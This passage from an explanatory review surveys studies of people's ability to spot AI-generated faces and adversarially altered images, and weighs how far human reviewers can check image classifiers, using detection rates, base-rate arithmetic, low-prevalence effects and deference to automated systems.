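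*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025) reports the least encouraging result. The study randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or to no training. The two groups started out about equally accurate, and afterwards the trained group was only 2.79 percentage points more accurate. It had become better at identifying synthetic faces but worse at identifying real ones, so part of its improvement on synthetic faces came from a greater tendency to call any face synthetic.

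### An hour or less on overall impressions

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, directed people's attention to the face as a whole instead of to rendering errors. Their method builds on an earlier finding that AI faces are "hyperaverage". Faces can be pictured as points in a space where each dimension is a way that faces can differ and the average face is at the centre. Faces with common features lie near the centre, and those with unusual features lie further out. A generator learns from a large collection of photographs in which common features are overrepresented, and its training seems to reinforce this imbalance, so the faces it produces cluster near the centre.

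AI faces tend to look more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real faces, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that people judge these six qualities accurately but draw the wrong conclusions from them. They often suspect that a slightly odd-looking face is AI-generated, although oddness is more typical of real faces. This would explain why untrained participants can score below chance.

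The researchers trained 45 people in a laboratory at the Australian National University (ANU).

1. Participants took a test of telling AI faces from human ones.
2. They saw around 100 other faces, each labelled as AI or human.
3. They rated these faces on the six qualities. Nobody told them which qualities went with AI faces, so they had to work that out from the labels.
4. They took another test with faces that had not appeared in the training.

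Dawel and colleagues say the practice takes about an hour. Eric Mah, who helped run a replication at the University of Victoria in Canada, told The Martlet that it takes about thirty minutes.

In one test, participants picked the AI face from a set of three, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Everyone improved, and several people came close to 100%. They also answered faster, whereas Gray's trained participants improved by taking longer.

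A test–retest control study, which measured how much people gain from taking the test twice, ruled out familiarity with the test as the explanation for the improvement. The Canadian team's online replication produced results that Dawel and colleagues describe as equally strong. The size of the improvement is less certain. MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, quotes the laboratory's director, Jim Tanaka, as saying that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent", presumably meaning percentage points.

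Training also improved people's sense of when they were right. In the team's 2023 research, the people most confident about spotting AI faces made the most errors. In the new study, confidence matched accuracy only after training. This could be useful because people who know which of their answers are unreliable can ask for a second opinion.

### Why the two methods gave such different results

The two studies used different tests, but d-prime allows a rough comparison. Under the usual model for a choice among three faces, 40% correct corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.2, and 80% to about 1.65. A person with a d-prime of 1.65 would pick the AI face from a pair about 88% of the time. After Gray's training, typical participants scored 48% and super-recognisers 64%.

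Dawel and colleagues think overall impressions are a better target for training than rendering errors, and research on other kinds of learning gives some support to this. In *Feature blindness*, people learned overall properties such as colour but not local details. A face's overall look is also present in every picture, whereas a given rendering error may appear in only a few.

But the two studies are not closely matched. Dawel's participants studied around 100 labelled faces in person, while Gray's saw six flawed examples and ten practice faces online. Gray's five-minute course on teeth and hair might have worked better if it had been longer. Both studies used StyleGAN3, but their sets of faces probably differed in difficulty, since Dawel's participants started slightly above chance and Gray's typical participants started below it.

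It is also unclear how much the six qualities contributed, because looking at 100 labelled faces is itself practice. A fair test would include a group that saw the same labelled faces but rated something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Equal scores would favour the practice view, while lower scores from that group would favour the translation view.

Either way, the learners could already see the qualities and mainly had to learn what they indicated. Reversing a mistaken rule would not explain the whole gain, because Gray's untrained participants would have been right only 58% of the time if they had reversed every answer on the pairs. Dawel's participants must also have learned to use the qualities more consistently, or to combine several of them. None of this required greater sensitivity to a faint signal, which someone would need to read an adversarial perturbation of two grey levels.

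### Whether the skill survives a delay

Neither study shows that the benefit lasts. Gray and colleagues had not yet done a follow-up and say their training "cannot be considered a lasting intervention". Dawel and colleagues list whether the benefit lasts as an open question. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team is working to shorten the training and make its effects last.

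The best evidence that the effects of training last comes from a different programme, DISCERN-AI. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, 2024) tested it in four preregistered experiments with 661 people, using faces from StyleGAN2, the predecessor of StyleGAN3. Gray and colleagues report that it had a large effect on people of typical ability, which lasted at least 20 days. According to the University of Southampton, the project randomly assigned people to training or a control group, tested them before and after, and used new images in the second test, which is a stronger design than Gray's.

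By contrast, people who learned about mammograms from feedback alone lost most of their improvement within a week. DISCERN-AI combines instructions with practice, and the instructions may have helped its participants remember what they learned. On this evidence, changes in AI-generated faces may be a greater obstacle to a lasting skill than forgetting.

### Whether the skill survives a new generator

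People have become worse at identifying AI images as generators have improved. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (2026), Das, of the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

These figures do not show how a trained person would do, since that person might use cues that most people ignore. They also concern AI images in general, and faces may be easier to judge than most. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time overall. They did best with human portraits and struggled with landscapes.

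Generators in use at the same time can also differ greatly in how often people detect their images. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 people images from five models that turn written descriptions into pictures. People identified 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. A general tendency to answer "real" would lower the figures for all five models, so it does not explain the gap. The pictures showed scenes, not faces, but the result means that people's scores on one generator's images may be a poor guide to their scores on another's.

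Results for faces changed similarly between StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. Super-recognisers scored above chance on StyleGAN2 faces in Dunn's research, but untrained super-recognisers scored at chance on StyleGAN3 faces in the study by Gray and colleagues. Gray and colleagues attribute the difference to improvements in the generator. This is plausible, but the choice of pictures may also matter, because untrained people scored very differently on StyleGAN3 faces in the two training studies.

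Rendering errors are the cues most likely to disappear. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* (2026) points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove them. Fraudsters can also discard any picture with a visible flaw. Research on morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the document, suggests that training can fail when such errors are gone. Gray and colleagues report that training helped in a 2018 study whose morphs had blurred hair and jawlines, but had no effect in a 2019 study in which other researchers removed these flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin.

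People's own rules can go out of date in the same way. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), most participants said they judged by skin texture, because AI faces often lack blemishes, and very few mentioned symmetry or overall balance. This seems to have worked fairly well on the faces in that study, but it would fail against a generator that draws convincing pores. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) argues that many of the visual rules people rely on come from earlier, less sophisticated systems. Training on today's faces could cause the same problem later if people keep trusting cues that no longer work.

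Averageness is more likely to persist, because it seems to come from how generators learn and not from a particular mistake. Any system that learns what faces look like from a large collection will be trained on common features far more often than rare ones. Dawel and colleagues therefore suggest that relying on overall impressions may work for longer than looking for rendering errors alone.

However, someone using a text-to-image generator can ask for a crooked nose or a strange expression. It may be even easier to generate many faces and keep the one that looks least average. Suppose trained people rate how average each face looks, the ratings for real and AI faces follow bell curves of equal width, and AI faces score 1.65 standard deviations higher on average. About 5% of AI faces would then look less average than a typical real face. If a fraudster generated 100 faces and kept the least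 average-looking one, that face would typically look less average than about 80% of real faces. Judging how average a face looks would still help people tell ordinary AI faces from ordinary photographs, but it would fail on AI faces chosen to look unusual.

No published study appears to have trained people on one generator's faces and tested them on a newer generator's. Dawel and colleagues say the useful clues may change from model to model, and they do not yet know whether updating the training pictures would be enough. Dunn told The Martlet that the next step is to test the training on newer and different generators.

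Such a test would need carefully chosen real photographs. In the study by Gray and colleagues, the real faces came from the same collection of photographs that StyleGAN3 was trained on, so the real and generated faces have a similar style. The real pictures had slightly stronger colours, but the researchers found little sign that participants used this. Faces from another generator might also differ from the photographs in lighting, framing or focus, and participants could then score well by noticing the style of the picture, without having learned anything about the face.

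## What human reviewers can do as a defence against adversarial images

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person checks a classifier's decisions and can overrule them. That person can protect against adversarial images by labelling them correctly despite the alteration, or by noticing that someone has altered them. People label altered images well without training, so training would improve their labelling little. It might help them notice alterations, which they do much less well.

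### Labelling an altered image correctly

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues tested both abilities with handwritten digits in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*. They ran two experiments with 300 people each and set no time limit. One used an attack that strongly changes a few pixels, and the other used an attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount. Participants correctly named 94.2% of the digits altered by the few-pixel attack and 82.7% of those altered by the every-pixel attack, compared with about 97% of the unaltered digits.

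The 82.7% figure comes from very heavily altered images. Harding and colleagues chose the images with the largest changes, and in the every-pixel experiment the average change was nearly 100 grey levels out of 255. Attacks on photographs usually make changes less than a tenth as large.

Participants also rated the similarity of pairs of images from 0 to 10. When a pair showed a digit before and after the few-pixel attack, ratings fell as the amount of change increased, and were about 1.8 points lower for the most altered images than for the least altered. The amount of change did not reliably affect whether people named the digit correctly. Participants therefore noticed alterations that did not affect their answers, but they could compare the altered copy with the original, which a reviewer usually can't.

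A reviewer who labels an image correctly can expose an attack without seeing the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues point out that faint noise added to a medical image leaves the anatomy unchanged, so a radiologist would see that the classifier's diagnosis doesn't match the image. This defence fails if the attacker changes the anatomy, as Zhou and colleagues' own image generator did. A radiologist who reads such a scan correctly will misdiagnose the patient unless they notice the alteration.

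### Noticing the alteration

The largest test with small perturbations is the survey of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Each person judged 50 pictures, which showed ten bird photographs in five versions each, one untouched and four with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. The table compares people's detection rates with the accuracy of two classifiers attacked on the same collection of bird photographs. Both classifiers use the DenseNet121 design, but only one is a robust classifier.

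| Largest change per pixel | Altered pictures that people flagged | Accuracy of the ordinary classifier | Accuracy of the robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 76.9% | 60.7% |
| 1 level | few | 0.05% | 51.4% |
| 2 levels | few | 0.00% | 42.5% |
| 4 levels | more than half | 0.01% | 26.7% |
| 8 levels | over 80% | 0.00% | 7.8% |

An attacker can defeat the ordinary classifier completely with a change of one level, which people nearly always miss, so a reviewer who only looks for alterations adds almost no protection. Pairing the reviewer with a robust classifier is more promising, because the attacker then needs larger changes to succeed reliably, and people can see those. But at about two levels, the robust classifier is still wrong more than half the time and few people notice anything. It is also 16 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier on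 untouched photographs.

These detection rates may be higher than a reviewer would achieve at work, because four out of five pictures in the survey were altered and participants saw several versions of the same photograph. But they had studied only two pairs of examples, and practice might improve their results. At the smallest budgets, the improvement would have to be large. When Guo and colleagues tested people with perturbations designed to affect a monkey's neurons, they could not detect the faintest ones even with the original for comparison.

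Some attacks don't limit how much each pixel can change, and instead recolour or redraw parts of the picture. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks of this kind on 346 people, who rated each picture from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The altered pictures averaged between −1.69 and −0.52, depending on the attack, and the untouched ones between +0.59 and +1.03. On average, people noticed all six attacks, although earlier papers had described such alterations as imperceptible. The participants were fairly capable reviewers, because to take part they had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six easy pairs.

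They had also been told to look for modifications. Without that hint, few people think of tampering. Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, asked 78 people, mostly computing students, why a classifier was doing badly at telling cats from dogs. Its training photographs had been altered so that a picture of a dog became a picture of a cat when shrunk to the classifier's input size. The alterations left visible dots, but only two people said someone had tampered with the images.

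After an explanation of the attack, participants looked for the three altered photographs in a set of seven. They flagged 57% of the altered photographs but also 37% of the untouched ones, a d-prime of only about 0.5. People who had just learned of the attack caught more altered photographs than those who already knew about it, but also flagged more untouched ones. A short briefing may therefore mostly make people warier.

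### When attacks are rare

False alarms matter more outside the laboratory, where nearly all images are untouched. If p is the share of images that are altered, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images are altered, and that an untrained reviewer catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The reviewer flags 8 altered images and 999 untouched ones, so only 0.8% of the 1,007 flags are correct. If training raises the hit rate to 95% and lowers the false alarm rate to 2%, the reviewer raises about 209 flags, of which an average of 9.5, or 4.5%, are correct.

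Nearly all of this gain comes from the fall in false alarms. If training only raised the hit rate to 95%, 0.9% of the flags would be right, compared with 3.8% if it only cut the false-alarm rate to 2%. Even a reviewer who caught 95% of the attacks could wrongly flag only about one untouched image in a thousand if half of the flags were to be right. Teaching people what untouched images look like may therefore help more than teaching them what attacks look like.

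The trained figures in this example are optimistic. They correspond to a d-prime of 3.7, more than twice what people reached after the more successful course on AI-generated faces. In the mammogram study, the radiologist who gained most from training caught 51% of the altered scans after it and flagged 3% of the real ones. With 10 altered scans in 10,000, a reviewer with those rates would flag about 305 scans, of which 5 would be altered. Staff would investigate about 60 scans for each altered one they found, and they might stop taking the flags seriously. Zhou and colleagues do expect clinics to tolerate some extra false alarms, because missing an attack is worse.

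People also tend to miss rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell images with a target from images without one did not reliably change. The size of this shift is uncertain because small studies reported the largest effects. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices, so experience is unlikely to solve the problem.

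Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose the untrained reviewer keeps a d-prime of 2.1 but becomes cautious enough to lower false alarms from 10% to 2%. The share of flagged images that are attacks rises from 0.8% to 2.6%, but the reviewer catches only 53% of the attacks instead of 80%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage a missed attack does.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. This complicates training, because feedback also helps people learn what to look for. If it continues when attacks are rare, nearly every message will confirm that there was nothing to find. In experiments, people stayed readier to report targets during long blocks in which targets were rare if these were separated by short blocks with common targets and feedback. An organisation could similarly mix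 known altered images into its reviewers' work. Even so, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect has proved hard to reduce.

Tiredness and boredom may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare.

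This doesn't fit easily with Caruso and colleagues' finding that sensitivity stays the same, since inattentive people should be worse at telling targets from non-targets. However, Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and the causes may differ between settings. If mind wandering is the main cause, shorter shifts would help reviewers more than another lesson on what perturbations look like.

### Too little time to look

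Human review also takes time. Before their training, the five radiologists in the mammogram study took between 51 and 136 minutes to judge 436 images, or about 7 to 19 seconds per image. At that pace, one person would need 19 to 52 hours to check 10,000 images. The two slowest radiologists were also the least accurate.

A self-driving car has to recognise a road sign in a fraction of a second, so nobody can review each decision before the car acts. Rushing the reviewer would not help, because Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations influenced people's answers when they saw images only briefly. In such systems, people can only test the classifier before it is used or check its decisions afterwards.

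For slower decisions, a program can choose which images people see. Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, to rate the same kinds of images that their participants rated. It accepted 95.8% of the untouched images and rejected about 90% of those altered by four of the six attacks. If 10 of 10,000 images were altered by one of those four, GPT-4o would send reviewers about 430 images, including 9 of the altered ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of altered images and wrongly flags 10% of untouched ones would then flag about 49, of which 7 would be altered.

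That is 15% instead of 0.8%, for less than a twentieth of the work, if the person and the program do not raise false alarms about the same pictures. But GPT-4o rejected only 29% of the pictures from the attack that was also the hardest for people to notice. A reviewer who sees only what the program passes on cannot catch the other 71%.

### Deference to the system

Reviewers may also follow the classifier when it is wrong. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes several experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. People were less accurate when a face-recognition system gave the wrong answer, because they tended to accept it. They also overturned many of its correct answers, so the average person working with an accurate system did worse than the system alone,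 even when the researchers told them exactly how accurate it was.

In their own experiments, Mueller and colleagues used a system that was right on all 160 pairs of faces, and they told participants that its accuracy on similar tests was above 99.9%. No participant was as accurate as the system. Some participants saw only the system's decision, and others saw its similarity score. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision leaned more towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A score is unlikely to help as much against adversarial images, since an attack can make a classifier highly confident in the wrong label.

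It seems sensible to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the classifier's. Mueller and colleagues had everyone judge each pair alone first, and the verdict they saw afterwards still shifted their second judgements. The first answer is the valuable one for security because the attacked system cannot influence it. If a program compares that answer with the classifier's label and sends any disagreement to another person, the reviewer never has to decide whether to trust the classifier.

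### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows what reviewers look for can avoid it, so any fixed set of visual cues becomes less useful once widely known. Kelly and colleagues expect alterations that blend better into the original photograph to leave fewer traces for people to find. In the mammogram study, the two radiologists who read both sets found the sharper fakes harder to identify overall than the coarser ones. AI-generated pictures have also become harder to detect as they lose their visible flaws. The studies reviewed in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* found no single way of looking that reliably separated generated faces from real ones.

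An attacker can avoid leaving visible grain, but making reviewers mislabel the image is harder. People will call a stop sign a stop sign as long as it still looks like one, so the attacker has to change what the picture shows to mislead both the reviewer and the classifier.

### The value of different errors

A human reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the classifier. Mueller and colleagues note that people and face-recognition systems tend to find the same pairs of faces difficult, so when the images are ordinary, a reviewer may fail on the same ones as the system. A reviewer should be more useful against adversarial images, because the attacker makes the classifier fail on pictures that people find easy.

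In a study by Fazlija and colleagues, the attack that was easiest for people to notice fooled a robust classifier on 92% of the pictures, while the hardest to notice fooled it on only 8%. They conclude that an attack's success against a classifier is unrelated to how hard it is for people to notice. In their data, the more successful attacks were mostly easier to notice, which is even better for the defender, but six attacks are too few to establish a pattern.

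Disagreement between a reviewer and a classifier is also a more useful warning than the reviewer's suspicion of tampering. Suppose that the classifier labels 95% of untouched images correctly and the reviewer 97%, that they never mislabel the same image, and that the reviewer also labels 97% of the altered images correctly. Among 10,000 images with 10 attacks, they will disagree about 809 times. Fewer than 10 of those disagreements will involve attacks, but about 500 will come from ordinary classifier mistakes. About 63% of the disagreements therefore reveal a classifier label that needs correcting, whereas more than 99% of the untrained reviewer's flags were false alarms.

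This independence may shrink as classifiers improve, since people respond strongly to perturbations made with robust networks. If developers make classifiers more like people, the attacks that still work may also mislead the reviewer.

### Comparison and pooling

An unaltered copy probably makes the reviewer's task easier. In the every-pixel experiment by Harding and colleagues, people named 82.7% of the altered digits correctly. When they saw the original next to the altered version, they recognised 95% of the time that both showed the same digit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a random guess between "same" and "different" is right half the time.

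Comparing two copies of an image by eye is less reliable when the changes are faint. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, volunteers who compared two copies of a face photograph picked the altered one only 60.8% of the time when no pixel value could change by more than 8 levels. If a trustworthy copy exists, a program can subtract one image from the other and find even a change of one level, so there is little reason to have a person do it. People are more useful when the copies differ for innocent reasons, such as compression or a new scan, and someone has to judge whether a difference matters. In the attack on cat and dog photographs, the most useful comparison would be with the shrunken version that the classifier receives, because anyone can see that it shows the wrong animal.

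Several reviewers can also combine their judgements. If n people rate an image and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their ratings has

d′ of the group = d′ of one person × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)r) )

The untrained reviewer in the earlier example has a d-prime of about 2.1. Three such people with independent errors (r = 0) would together reach about 3.7, the same as the highly trained reviewer. Adding two untrained people could therefore help an organisation as much as a training course, and no course has yet been shown to work. But if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the three would reach only 2.6, and adding more people could not raise this above 3.0. People who have taken the same course may look for the same cues, which would raise the correlation and make pooling less useful.

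Pooling reviewers' judgments is not a practical defence against the faintest perturbations. When each pixel changes by at most two levels, a limit that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, more than 400 people with independent errors would have to judge each picture to match the network.

### When untrained reviewers are the better check

A reviewer who has learned to use a classifier's features may lose the independence that made their judgement valuable. Suppose a reviewer learned the earlier rule, which combined an animal's shape with the average brightness of 10,000 pixels. They would do better on ordinary pictures than someone who judged by shape alone, but the attacked ones would fool both them and the classifier.

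People who have not learned the classifier's features are therefore better reviewers when they already recognise the objects well and the attack leaves those objects visible. Road signs, animals and handwritten digits meet these conditions. Reviewers need enough time, and they should label each image before seeing the classifier's label. They may need professional training, as radiologists do, but not training in the classifier's features.

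Knowledge of those patterns is more useful for tasks that untrained people cannot do, such as telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, because their labels would only be guesses. It can also help people predict a classifier's mistakes, as with the rulers in the skin-cancer photographs. Training for this purpose should teach people what the classifier relies on while they still judge the images in their own way. If a task needs both kinds of knowledge, an organisation can give them to different people and keep the person who labels the images unaware of what the classifier uses.
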